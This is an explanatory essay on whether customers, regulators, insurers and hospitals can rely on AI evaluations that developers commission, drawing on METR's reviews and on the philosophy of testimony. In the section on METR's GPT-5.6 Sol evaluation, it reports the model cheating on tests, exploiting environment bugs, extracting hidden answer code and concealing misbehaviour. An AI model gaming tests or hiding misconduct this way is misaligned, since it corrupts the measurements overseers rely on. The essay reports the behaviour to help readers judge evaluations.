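# Relying on AI evaluations that someone else commissioned

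## What an evaluation is, who commissions it and who else relies on it

An AI evaluation is a structured test or review of an AI system, or of its developer's practices, that supports or undermines a stated claim. The claim may be narrow (the model answers chemistry questions as well as a graduate student) or broad (the model will not help anyone build a weapon). The commissioning party, often the developer, orders the evaluation and sets its question, and an evaluator carries it out. Outside parties, such as customers, regulators, insurers and officials in other countries, then read the result or a summary of it and want to act on it. They did not choose the question, and much of the evidence never reaches them. The evaluation may give the commissioning party good reasons to trust the system. Those reasons transfer if they also become an outside party's reasons, in whole or in part.

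### What an evaluation produces

The most familiar product of an evaluation is a score. An evaluator gives a model a fixed set of tasks and counts the successes, often using a second model to do the grading. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, covers tests of this sort in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance excludes several other kinds of evaluation, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system's safeguards; propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in some way; and human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have, for example, an internet search. Even a simple score is uncertain. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example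 of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval for that score, roughly the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

Some evaluations produce an expert's judgement instead. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of specialists who tried their own biological scenarios on a version of the company's model that answers any request. The specialists then scored how useful the model's guidance would be to an expert like themselves and to a novice.

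An evaluator can also review what a developer has written about its own risks. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, so someone who hears only that METR agreed would miss its criticisms. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey was too small and too coarse. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on that evidence alone, but evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own test results, persuaded it.

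Miranda Bogen complains in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that people use "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes as names for wildly different activities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. It defines an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party, meant to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that an organisation meets the applicable standards. NTIA, a US government agency, says in *AI System Evaluations* (2024) that an audit should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limits and about the controls around it. In what follows, "audit" means an evaluation by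 someone other than the developer that checks claims against a standard, usually with access to non-public information. A finding that a developer ran every test its own safety policy requires is therefore an audit finding, while a score of 83% is not one by itself, because it has no pass mark.

### Who does the commissioning

ISAE 3000, an accounting-profession standard for checking things other than financial accounts, calls the party that commissions the work the "engaging party". According to BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, this may be a regulator, a third party, or the organisation whose work is being examined. For the most advanced AI systems, it is usually that organisation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside evaluations typically happen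 when a developer either opts in or commissions and pays for them, and that the developer controls the terms in both cases. The developer also decides who gets access to its models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes. Laws are beginning to change this in some places. Illinois, for example, will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028.

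Organisations use the label "third-party" for evaluations with different degrees of independence from the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026) sorts evaluations into first-party (in-house), second-party (contracted) and third-party (independent), so an outside laboratory under contract to the developer is a second party. OpenAI calls its whole programme "third party assessments", although it offers to pay every assessor. Some decline, and no payment depends on the result. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, uses the same phrase for work meant to confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement a firm's expertise. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early audits which found that many "external" assessments were hybrids, in which the developer picked and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto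 unfavourable findings.

### From the question to the published summary

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example to follow from start to finish, because METR was unusually open about how the evaluation came about.

An evaluation starts with a question. METR used its own test, the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) also gave a view on whether the model reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI had defined. So the evaluator chose the method, and the developer supplied part of the standard. OpenAI knows which other questions it considered asking outsiders and decided not to ask, but the public mostly doesn't. When METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, METR (2025) noted that OpenAI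 had not asked it to determine the risk the model would pose. Without that note, readers could easily have taken the review for a verdict on the model.

OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and to a version without its usual guardrails, both through a programming interface. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR also received a set-up guide and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire. Outside parties can read this list, but only OpenAI knows what else it had and did not share.

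When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. It exploited bugs in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
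| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | beyond 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR regarded none of these numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not reach the Critical threshold. METR's summary mentions those scores but does not include them.

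Last, the developer may have a say in what is published. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR reports an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result. It adds in a footnote that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability". The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published also require assessors to submit publications for written approval, and treat outputs of unreleased models as confidential. In the gpt-oss case, METR made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft. A developer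 that reviews a draft can tell what was changed afterwards, but the public knows about this edit only because METR disclosed it.

The developer keeps its advantage after publication because it knows what it has changed in the model since the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Producing facts and analysing them

METR reached its conclusion through two kinds of work. It produced new facts by running the model on tasks, and it analysed facts that someone else had supplied when it weighed OpenAI's scores and questionnaire answers. Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues on the forum LessWrong that people conflate the two far too often, and he cites *Frontier AI Auditing* as an example. He classes tests of dangerous capabilities and attempts to break into a company's network as generating facts, and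 METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as analysing evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, does both.

Buck thinks the skills differ enough that one organisation need not do both jobs. He also expects that when the risks become serious, outsiders will generate only a small share of the relevant facts and the companies will report the rest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to rely less on the company's word as the required level of assurance rises, which favours an auditor who can check facts at the source. These positions are partly compatible, because one firm could test and another could weigh the results, but somebody still has to decide which of the supplied facts are worth checking.

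The distinction matters to outside parties because it changes whose honesty they rely on. If METR reports that a model failed a task, a reader relies on METR's competence and candour, and on OpenAI having supplied the model it claimed to supply. If METR reasons from scores that OpenAI shared, the reader also relies on OpenAI for the scores. A single evaluation can change from one kind of work to the other. The GPT-5.6 Sol exercise was meant to produce a measurement, but the measurement turned out to be unusable and the conclusion rested partly on OpenAI's figures, so the headline was not an independent measurement.

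### The outside parties and what they have to decide

Kalkar and colleagues warn against confusing the party being evaluated with the people whose decisions the evidence should support. Evaluations usually assess developers, and developers' questions tend to shape them, but the people below have other questions.

A business has to decide whether to buy a system, which tasks to use it for, and how much human supervision it needs. The task can matter more than the model. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the same model might screen job applicants or draft emails, and that only the screening may call for independent evaluation. Businesses rarely have the developer's technical information. They may also want an evaluation for legal reasons. Brundage and colleagues note that the legal standard of care is unsettled, so a court may later judge that a business was negligent in adopting a system,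 and a credible audit helps to show that it took reasonable care.

An individual user faces a smaller version of the choice, usually with no technical staff to help. They decide whether to ask the system about a rash or a tenancy agreement, and how far to act on the answer. A person affected by a system may have had no choice about its use. A rejected job applicant, for example, did not select the screening software and may not have known about it. She has to decide whether to accept or contest the outcome. She can learn little from an average score over thousands of applicants about how well the software works for people with a record like hers.

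Regulators decide whether to permit a use, restrict it or open an investigation. Unlike the others, they can sometimes demand evidence, but what they receive depends on the records available. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency depended on an outside developer to answer data requests about the agency's algorithm. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide it completely, credibly and on time, and later audits suffered.

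An insurer must either cover AI-related harm at some price or exclude it. According to Brundage and colleagues, some insurers exclude it because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and poorly characterised; insurers want evaluations to provide standardised data that they can use to set a premium. A government must decide whether to accept another country's test or repeat it with its own staff. It may see more information than the public does. The Canadian guidance distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, what they may tell trusted actors such as governments, and what the developer needs to know to fix a fault.

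### Trust, reliance and good reasons

All of these people want to rely on a system, meaning to act on the expectation that it will perform as claimed. Trust is a narrower idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers take it to be reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about whether that factor is the other person's goodwill, their moral commitments, or something else. The usual example is an alarm clock, whose owner relies on it and is disappointed, but not betrayed, if it fails. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that if trust requires the right kind of motive in the one trusted, AI systems do not seem to be proper objects of trust.

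It helps to distinguish an outside party's reliance on the system from any trust it has in the developer and in the evaluator. Reliance and trust also concern particular things. One might trust OpenAI to answer a questionnaire truthfully without trusting it to delay a profitable release, and trust METR to report what it saw without assuming that it saw enough.

The same finding can push these attitudes in opposite directions. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, and noted, based on its own observations and incidents OpenAI shared, that the model concealed misbehaviour. That is a reason to rely on the model less, but METR took it as reassuring about OpenAI, because the company had caught the behaviour and passed incidents on, which suggested that it would also catch worse behaviour. This inference is open to question. A company that detects clumsy misconduct may still miss careful misconduct,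 and METR says it could become *more* worried if later models appeared better behaved. An outside party who asks only whether the evaluation was "positive" will miss all of this.

Whether people trust something is also separate from whether they should. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of independent verification organisations, which are proposed licensed bodies that would check AI systems. Much of the structure and knowledge needed to design these bodies does not yet exist. The encyclopedia separates justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who really is trustworthy. A hospital's trust is justified but not well-grounded if it studies a careful evaluation and is deceived anyway, and well-grounded but not justified if it picks a vendor by its logo and the vendor happens to be trustworthy.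 Outside parties can strengthen only the justification for their trust, and how much they need depends on what they stand to lose, so evidence that is good enough for drafting emails with an AI system may be far too weak for setting drug doses with it.

### The order of the checks

An outside party should order its checks so that an early failure makes the later ones unnecessary. It should first ask whether another party's reasons to trust the evaluation can become its own, and then whether the evaluation answers the question the outside party has, since even a flawless test of a different use doesn't help it. Next, it should check the evaluator's independence and access, the results that nobody published, and the evidence that the evaluator used but did not release. A certificate, a label or a foreign government's test combines several of these matters into one mark, so the reader has to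 separate them again. It is worth working out how far to rely on the evaluation only after these checks, with numbers where there are any. Much of the difficulty depends on the evaluator, who decides how to write for readers who did not commission the work, and the lawmaker, who decides what those readers are entitled to see.

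## Whether a reason to trust can be passed on

Suppose a company sells software that summarises patients' medical records, and pays a laboratory to test it. The laboratory reports to the company that the software left out a recorded drug allergy in 2 of 4,000 summaries and is safe for routine use. A salesperson forwards the report to a hospital. The company has a reason to rely on its software, but it is less clear whether the hospital has the same reason, a weaker one or none. This question belongs to the epistemology of testimony, where "testimony" means anything one person tells another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, much of the interest in the subject centres on whether testimony can generate knowledge or only transmit it, and whether our justification for believing it comes down to perception, memory and inference.

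The philosopher J. L. Austin thought that the right to say "I know" could pass from one person to another. Someone who has received a promise can make further promises based on it, and someone who has heard "I know" can likewise say that he knows, at second hand. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, defends Austin but acknowledges that the hearer may have no idea what entitles the speaker to her belief, which makes it hard to see how her entitlement could become his. The hospital is in this position, because it has never seen the 4,000 summaries or met the people who checked them.

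### The report as evidence

One answer is that the laboratory's statement is evidence, much like a thermometer reading. Schmitt calls this position evidentialism in *The Assurance View of Testimony*. In its simplest version, the hearer infers that a claim is true from the fact that the speaker made it and from what he already knows about how reliable such statements are. David Hume similarly thought that we believe witnesses because we are used to finding that their reports match the facts.

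On this view, it doesn't matter in itself who ordered the report or whom the laboratory was writing to. The company, the hospital and a journalist who finds the report by chance all have the same evidence if they know the same things about the laboratory. In practice, the company knows more. It chose this laboratory, perhaps over others, dealt with its staff, and knows what it asked them to leave out. The hospital gets the report without most of the evidence about how far to believe it.

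The report's two claims also differ as evidence. If the laboratory counted correctly, 2 omissions in 4,000 summaries is a fact that the hospital can combine with how many of its own patients have recorded allergies and how often a pharmacist would catch an omission. "Safe for routine use" is mainly evidence of what the laboratory thinks, and the hospital can do little with it until it learns what the laboratory considered routine.

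Hinchman objects that views of this kind make it reasonable to take a speaker's word only when the hearer doesn't need to. If he has good evidence that she is reliable, he can treat her as a gauge, and her giving her word adds nothing. Requiring such evidence would also make ordinary life difficult. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, pointed out that most people could not find reasons for believing a thousandth part of what others tell them. But the objection has less force when the hearer is a hospital buying software, because its purchasing committee should be able to say why it thinks the laboratory is reliable. Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, suggests that a young child may trust a parent without understanding any reason to do so, while an adult in a professional setting might need to understand one.

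### Inheriting the evaluator's justification

Tyler Burge starts from a more generous principle, that a person may accept what someone presents as true if he understands it and has no stronger reasons not to. Burge and others who take this approach compare testimony with memory. Someone who remembers eating cereal for breakfast doesn't have to infer that he ate it from the reliability of his memory. His memory preserves the belief, and whatever justified it at breakfast still supports it now, even if he can no longer say what that was. If testimony preserves justification between people as memory does within one person, the hospital's belief rests on the 4,000 summaries, although nobody there has read them.

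John Hardwig reached a similar position by looking at how scientists work. He discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it. If a person can't know something from evidence that other people hold, then no single person knows what the paper reports. Hardwig thought that a layperson may rationally believe what an expert says without having the expert's reasons, if the layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons.

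Many evaluations have this structure, including METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol, which rested partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores. If justification passes along such a chain, the reader's justification can be no better than that of OpenAI's testers, and METR's careful reasoning from the scores would not make up for a mistake in producing them. Burge's exception also matters more here than in conversation. A stranger who gives directions has no obvious motive to mislead, but a laboratory that depends on the company for its next contract does, so the hospital has one of those "stronger reasons not to" believe the report even before reading it.

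Jennifer Lackey denies that speakers pass on their own knowledge. In her best-known example, a creationist teacher who rejects the theory of evolution teaches it accurately because it is on the syllabus. Her pupils come to know facts about evolution that she doesn't know herself, because she doesn't believe them. Lackey concludes that what matters is whether the speaker's words are reliable, regardless of what the speaker believes. Zimmerman (2008), reviewing Lackey's book *Learning from Words*, judges that she argues successfully for this point.

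Critics replied that somebody further back, from whom the teacher learned the theory, did know it. Horvath (2008), in *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety*, accepts that Lackey has other cases in which a hearer comes to know something that nobody knew before. Horvath also offers a counterexample to the weaker claim that someone in the chain must have had access to a source other than testimony.

An automated evaluation can resemble these cases. One model answers the questions, a second model grades the answers, and a script writes the score on a web page. The first person to know the score may be a member of the public who opens the page. If so, no evaluator had a justified belief in the score to pass on, and any justification the reader has comes from how well somebody built and checked the process. A technician who is privately convinced that the medical software is dangerous is like Lackey's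 teacher. She may still count the omissions correctly, and the hospital can learn the count from her report. An outside party would therefore be mistaken to concentrate on whether the evaluators are sincere. The reader relies on the final wording of a report, and a sincere evaluator's findings can go wrong in the drafting or when a client's lawyers edit them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* mention another objection, which concerns practical stakes. If the hospital inherited the laboratory's full justification, it would seem as entitled as the laboratory to act on the figure. But the hospital may need a stronger justification, because an error could send a patient into anaphylactic shock, whereas the laboratory risks its reputation.

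### Assurance

The two answers so far mostly leave out the fact that the laboratory gave its word. Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* argues that when a speaker tells someone something, she openly takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives her audience a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence.

Nickel illustrates the assurance view with Frost, who tells a friend that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. If Macy challenges the friend to show this, the friend can reply that Frost told him so, without searching the catalogue, and Frost then has to give the reasons. Philosophers call this passing the epistemic buck. If Frost had only heard about the diaries from someone else, the demand for reasons may pass to that person. In the same way, a hospital questioned by a regulator will want to answer that the laboratory told it so, and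 the laboratory may answer that the company supplied the patient records, but someone along the chain has to have checked.

Hinchman gives a more exact account. A speaker tells a hearer something when she asserts it intending to give him access to an entitlement to believe it through his recognising that intention, and he does recognise it. The entitlement is prima facie, so it holds unless something defeats it. She makes it available by speaking, and he acquires it by trusting her. If she tells him that it is noon and he simply doesn't treat this as any reason to think so, he slights her. She would have no such grievance if he had overheard her telling somebody else the time. Nor would she have one if he had seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post, since he would then be doubting the watch and not her. Likewise, a hospital can question a laboratory's test set without accusing anyone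 of dishonesty.

People can assert things without assuring anyone of them. A student who answers an exam question does not expect the examiner to rely on the answer. In Hinchman's example, a speaker corrects someone about the history of a logical paradox, then tells the listener not to take his word for it but to look it up in a particular ancient author. The speaker still asserts the claim but declines to vouch for it. Evaluators do the same when they publish a finding with a notice that readers should make their own assessment. Readers can do so if the data are attached. Otherwise, they have neither the evaluator's assurance nor another way to support the finding.

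Taking responsibility for a claim does not obviously make the claim more likely to be true. On Schmitt's reading, Moran answers that an assurance by itself gives the hearer some reason to believe, but whether that reason is a good one depends on background conditions, such as whether the speaker is sincere and took proper care in forming her belief. Schmitt doubts that an assurance by itself gives the hearer any reason to believe. He accepts that it can give someone a practical reason to trust the speaker, but asks how it could help justify a belief.

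Schmitt also thinks that Moran's comparison between assuring and promising fails. A careless promise still binds the person who makes it, so the other party has good reason to count on it, but a careless assurance gives no good reason to believe anything. A half-hearted promise also binds as firmly as an emphatic one, whereas a half-hearted assurance is a weaker reason to believe than a firm one. Both points apply to evaluation reports. A laboratory that says it is "moderately confident" gives the hospital less reason to believe its result than one that says it is sure, and a laboratory that never ran the test gives the hospital no reason, even if it formally signed the report.

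Nickel describes a more practical connection between responsibility and truth. A speaker who knows that people may demand her reasons will try to say only what she can justify. This makes her statements more reliable, and a hearer who understands the situation can take that into account. The mechanism is plausible, but in a commissioned evaluation it depends on who is likely to demand reasons, and the laboratory expects questions from the company. The company will certainly object if the laboratory reports 20 omissions when there were 2, but it may be content with a report of 2 when there were 20. The prospect of a complaint therefore protects the company against the errors it minds. An outside party with the opposite interest should expect less protection, unless the laboratory also has to answer to people who would suffer from a flattering mistake.

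An assurance can also go wrong when everyone seems to have good credentials. Nickel discusses Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and dean, whose university determined in 2011 that he had based much of his work on fraudulent data. Colleagues and doctoral students who had no part in the fraud had believed him. He was well trained and had a reputation to lose, and scientific journals had vetted his work. On the assurance view, their trust seems justified. Nickel considers this a problem for the view, and prefers one on which relying on testimony in demanding settings such as science requires substantial independent checks. AI testing is surely one of those settings.

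### The overhearer

The laboratory wrote to the company, so the hospital seems to be an overhearer. Hinchman accepts that someone who merely overhears a claim can't become entitled to believe it by accepting the speaker's invitation to trust her, because she did not invite him. The overhearer has to reason that she is trustworthy on this question, that she has shown what she believes, and that it is therefore probably true. Hinchman thus agrees with the evidence view about overhearers.

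Critics of the assurance view, including Lackey, find this hard to accept. The overhearer and the person addressed hear the same words from the same speaker, spoken with the same care and honesty. If both believe her and know the same things about her, it is difficult to see how one could know what the other does not. And if she is unreliable, the person she addressed has no better reason to believe her than the overhearer does.

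Defenders can reply that the two listeners differ in what they need. Hinchman (2012), in *Can Trust Itself Ground a Reason to Believe the Trusted?*, says that someone who trusts a speaker addressing him relies on her attitude to him as well as her attitude to the claim. He can therefore reasonably believe her without positive evidence that she is trustworthy, but the overhearer cannot. This explains why the person addressed feels let down in a special way when the claim is false. It is less convincing as an account of who *knows*, because a speaker can have a warm attitude towards her audience and still be sloppy.

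Another part of Hinchman's work gives a better reason to think that overhearers are at a disadvantage. Nickel illustrates it with an example in which Henrik wonders whether leftovers in a refrigerator are still edible, and Serena assures him that they are. Suppose instead that Serena says nothing, and Henrik has a device that detects her belief that the food is edible. He learns less than he would from her assurance, because her standards may not be his. He may have just recovered from food poisoning, for example. If she had been speaking to him, she could have adjusted what she said to what he needed to know.

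The hospital's position is rather like Henrik's with the device. The laboratory judged the software safe for routine use with the company's needs in mind, and the company may have been thinking of small clinics, where a doctor reads the full record anyway. The conclusion may therefore be false for an emergency department, even though the laboratory was honest and skilled. The hospital lacks an answer to its own question, and it can make up for this by finding out which standard the laboratory used. This makes the overhearer problem much less mysterious. It also suggests why the figure of 2 in 4,000 is more useful to others than the verdict is. The figure depends on fewer of the company's assumptions, though the choice of the 4,000 records is one of them.

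Overhearing also has an advantage. Hinchman notes in passing that an overheard remark can be more convincing than one addressed to the listener, and that people find it easier to believe that someone is lying to them than to a stranger. An internal memo in which a developer's staff admit a weakness may persuade outsiders more than a public statement, since the staff were not trying to influence them. A memo that praises the product is weaker evidence, because employees also write to please their managers.

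It is also uncertain how many readers of evaluation reports are overhearers. Hinchman counts a journal's readers among the people an author can tell something, so an evaluator who publishes a report for general use is presumably telling all of its readers. For unclear cases, he uses the analogy of a host who posts party invitations around the block and misjudges who will see them, so that strangers from nearby streets turn up. The host can fairly say they weren't invited, but has to take responsibility for leading them to think they were. An evaluator who writes a private report and lets the client quote it in advertising is in the same position.

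When the salesperson forwards the laboratory's report, the company may be giving the hospital its own assurance that an independent laboratory found the software safe. The company is responsible for that claim, but making it doesn't turn the laboratory's assurance to the company into an assurance to the hospital.

### What trust adds to reliance

The assurance view depends heavily on what trust is. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys attempts to identify what trust involves beyond reliance. We rely on a physician's training, but we also expect her to act in our interest and feel wronged if she does not.

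For Annette Baier, the extra factor is goodwill, and trusting people means relying on their goodwill towards us. On this account the hospital can hardly trust the laboratory, which may not know that the hospital exists. The hospital could trust it only if the laboratory's goodwill extended to anyone who might use the software. A sense of duty towards unknown patients may be goodwill of that kind, but a hospital would have little evidence of it.

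Katherine Hawley's account of trust suits strangers better. For her, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet that commitment. She imagines a worker who predictably brings too much lunch to the office, and a hungry colleague who comes to count on the leftovers. If the worker eats everything one day, the colleague goes hungry but has no reason to feel betrayed, because the worker never committed to feeding him. Some users of evaluations are in the colleague's position. A small company may have relied for years on a large developer's voluntary test results, although no one ever committed to publishing them.

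Hawley's formula leaves open whether a commitment to one party can support another party's trust. In everyday life, such a commitment often seems to do so. A grandmother can trust the childminder to fetch her grandson from school, although the childminder promised only the parents. By the same reasoning, if the laboratory has promised the company that it will count omissions accurately, the hospital can trust it to do so.

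The hospital cannot extend this trust to things the laboratory never undertook to do. The laboratory has not promised anyone that it will test emergency records or announce later that the result is out of date. Some of its commitments may also work against the hospital. For example, METR has a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI, and a reader who trusts METR to honour its commitments has to expect it to honour that one too. An outside party should therefore find out what the evaluator promised and to whom, because "They are committed professionals" is too vague to support trust in any particular act.

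In many cases an outside party may not need trust. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes an attitude that some philosophers call confidence. A patient who knows nothing about the motives of a hospital's staff may still expect good treatment, because licensing, professional norms and law constrain what they do. On this view, when two parties' interests may conflict, people should depend on such guarantees and need trust less. Manzini and colleagues work at Google, which develops AI systems, yet they also think evidence from third-party governance is needed before users trust developers. For a hospital and a laboratory that have never dealt with each other, confidence seems a more realistic aim than trust.

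A different problem is that the AI system itself seems to lack the motives that trust requires. Manzini and colleagues report two replies. One is that people can trust AI systems in a derived sense, by trusting those who designed or tested them. The other is that reliance depends on regular and predictable behaviour, which AI systems often lack. People's dealings with these systems are full of uncertainty, and uncertainty is part of every trust relationship, so the concept of trust may apply. Durán and Pozzi describe an account on which trusting an AI system just means relying on it without monitoring it.

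The second reply seems weak. Unpredictable behaviour is a reason to rely on a system less, and calling the attitude "trust" doesn't make the system more predictable. The derived sense is more useful because it directs questions to people who can answer them. If the software omits an allergy, the hospital can ask the company why it shipped the software and the laboratory why it missed the fault. An evaluation can directly support reliance on the system within the conditions of the test, but trust, if it is involved at all, concerns the people who supplied and tested it.

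### Reasons that show only that trust would be useful

Pamela Hieronymi separates reasons that bear on whether a person is trustworthy from reasons that show only that it would be good to trust her, which philosophers call reasons of the wrong kind. Someone whose friend is accused of a crime may have excellent reasons to want to believe she is innocent, since the friendship may not survive his doubts, but this isn't evidence about whether she did it. Hieronymi argues that the more his attitude depends on such reasons, the less he really trusts her.

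Outside parties have many reasons to accept a report that have no bearing on whether it is accurate. A hospital may have already announced that it will introduce the software in the spring. A ministry may want to accept an ally's test because a refusal would offend the ally, and an investor may need an evaluation of any kind to close a funding round. These can be sensible reasons to *act* as if one accepted the report, but they do not make the software safer or the laboratory more careful. The same is true of wanting to avoid the slight that Hinchman describes. A hospital that fears insulting a well-known evaluator can still ask politely for the data.

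A buyer can reasonably trust a new laboratory with a small, harmless job to see how it behaves. He has decided to rely on the laboratory before he has much reason to believe it, but he has limited the damage in case he is wrong. It would be a mistake to record that decision as a finding, because someone might cite "we have used them before" the next year as evidence of good work.

### What a layperson can judge

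All of this assumes that the hospital can tell whether a laboratory is reliable. Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust without the knowledge to assess what they say. He thought five kinds of evidence might be available: the arguments the experts exchange, the agreement of other experts, what qualified people say about the two experts' competence, the two experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

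A layperson can't follow every argument between experts, but sometimes an expert points out a fault that anyone can see. A reader who knows nothing about machine learning can understand why METR objected when Anthropic counted missing survey answers as "no", and can then look for Anthropic's reply. How smoothly each side argues is a poorer guide, because an expert who is bad at their subject can still debate well.

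It is easy to count how many experts agree and give that number too much weight. Goldman warns that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if he would have agreed with the first whatever the truth was, as a guru's disciples would. Similarly, five reviews of an AI system that all start from the developer's own test scores count for little more than one. A layperson who can't judge any of the reviews can still ask where each got its figures.

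Relying on credentials still requires someone to judge the body that awards them, and credentials help only if people check them. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely thought she was a competent professional, and learning that she was unqualified would have changed their minds. An expert's interests are usually easier for an outsider to discover, because understanding a contract or a source of funding takes no technical knowledge. But a paid evaluator may still be right, since an interest only gives an expert a motive to slant the result.

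Goldman put most hope in track records. A layperson can't check an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. Some claims in AI evaluation can be checked in the same way. If a laboratory reports that a system can't complete a certain task, and ordinary users have it doing the task a month later, anyone can count that against the laboratory. Claims about rare disasters are harder to check, because one would expect a year without a catastrophe if the evaluator was right, and very often also if the evaluator was wrong. Track records are the easiest method for outside parties to use, but they give little help on the questions where those parties most need to identify the better expert. For those questions, outside parties have to rely on the other four methods.

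### Evidence, assurance and the right to complain

People who ask whether the hospital can "rely on" the laboratory's report may be asking about the evidence in the report, the laboratory's assurance that it is true, or the hospital's standing to complain if it turns out to be false. The philosophical views treat these differently.

| | Evidence | Assurance | Standing to complain |
|---|---|---|---|
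| Evidence view | Passes to anyone who has the report and can judge its source | Counts only as a further sign of reliability | No account of it |
| Transmission view | May stay with the evaluator and still support the reader's belief | Not needed, so long as someone presents the claim as true | No account of it |
| Assurance view | Passes as on the evidence view | Reaches only the people whom the evaluator addresses | Belongs to those people, though some would include bystanders |

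An outside party can have evidence about a system, an assurance that it is safe, or someone to hold responsible without having the other two. If a laboratory posts its complete test logs and draws no conclusion, readers have plenty of evidence but no assurance that the system is safe. If it publishes only the sentence "we tested this system and stand behind it", readers have an assurance and someone to blame, but almost nothing to examine. A hospital that obtains a confidential report through a leak may have better evidence than readers in either case, but it can hardly demand an explanation from the laboratory.

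Hinchman thinks a speaker answers only to the person she told, so only that person has standing to complain. Nickel reports that Krista Lawlor, who has written a book on assurance, gives bystanders the same right to challenge the speaker as the intended audience has. There is some empirical evidence that people do not ordinarily grant bystanders this right. Nickel accepts that they may not, but thinks privacy could explain why. It is intrusive to demand reasons from someone who was talking to somebody else, but that has no bearing on whether the bystander was justified in believing her.

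If Nickel is right, the restriction should not apply when there is no privacy to protect. When an evaluator publishes a report, readers who ask for the evaluator's reasons aren't intruding on a private conversation, so they may ask even if the developer paid for the report and the first page names only the developer. If the report was really confidential, the evaluator can more fairly refuse. Readers' standing to ask is moral and conversational. Whether a court would also award damages is a separate question that depends on the law.

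All three views hold that a careless or dishonest evaluator gives no one a good reason to believe its report, and that contrary evidence can defeat whatever reason a report supplied. They also agree that an outsider with good evidence of the evaluator's reliability may believe the report, whoever commissioned it. Hinchman, whose view allows the most trust without evidence, adds a condition that applies to every outside party. He holds that trust is unreasonable when there is good evidence that the speaker is untrustworthy and the hearer ought to have that evidence, even if he has never looked at it. A hospital that doesn't ask who paid the laboratory is therefore no more justified in trusting it than one that asked and ignored the answer.

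## Checking that the evaluation answers your own question

The hospital may have good reasons to believe the laboratory's report and still be unable to use it. The laboratory tested one version of the summarising software on 4,000 records, but the hospital wants to know how often the version it buys will leave out an allergy in its own emergency department. So before checking the laboratory's independence, the hospital should write down the claim it needs and compare it with the claim the laboratory tested.

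"The software is safe" is too vague to check against a report. A usable claim might be that version 3.2, with the settings the supplier will install, omits a recorded allergy in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries of emergency records written in English or Polish. The hospital can check whether the report covers each part of that claim. It will rarely cover them all. A report that doesn't match the claim exactly can still be useful, but the hospital needs some reason to think the difference is harmless. In several evaluations from 2026, a difference of this kind changed the result completely.

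### Version and safeguards

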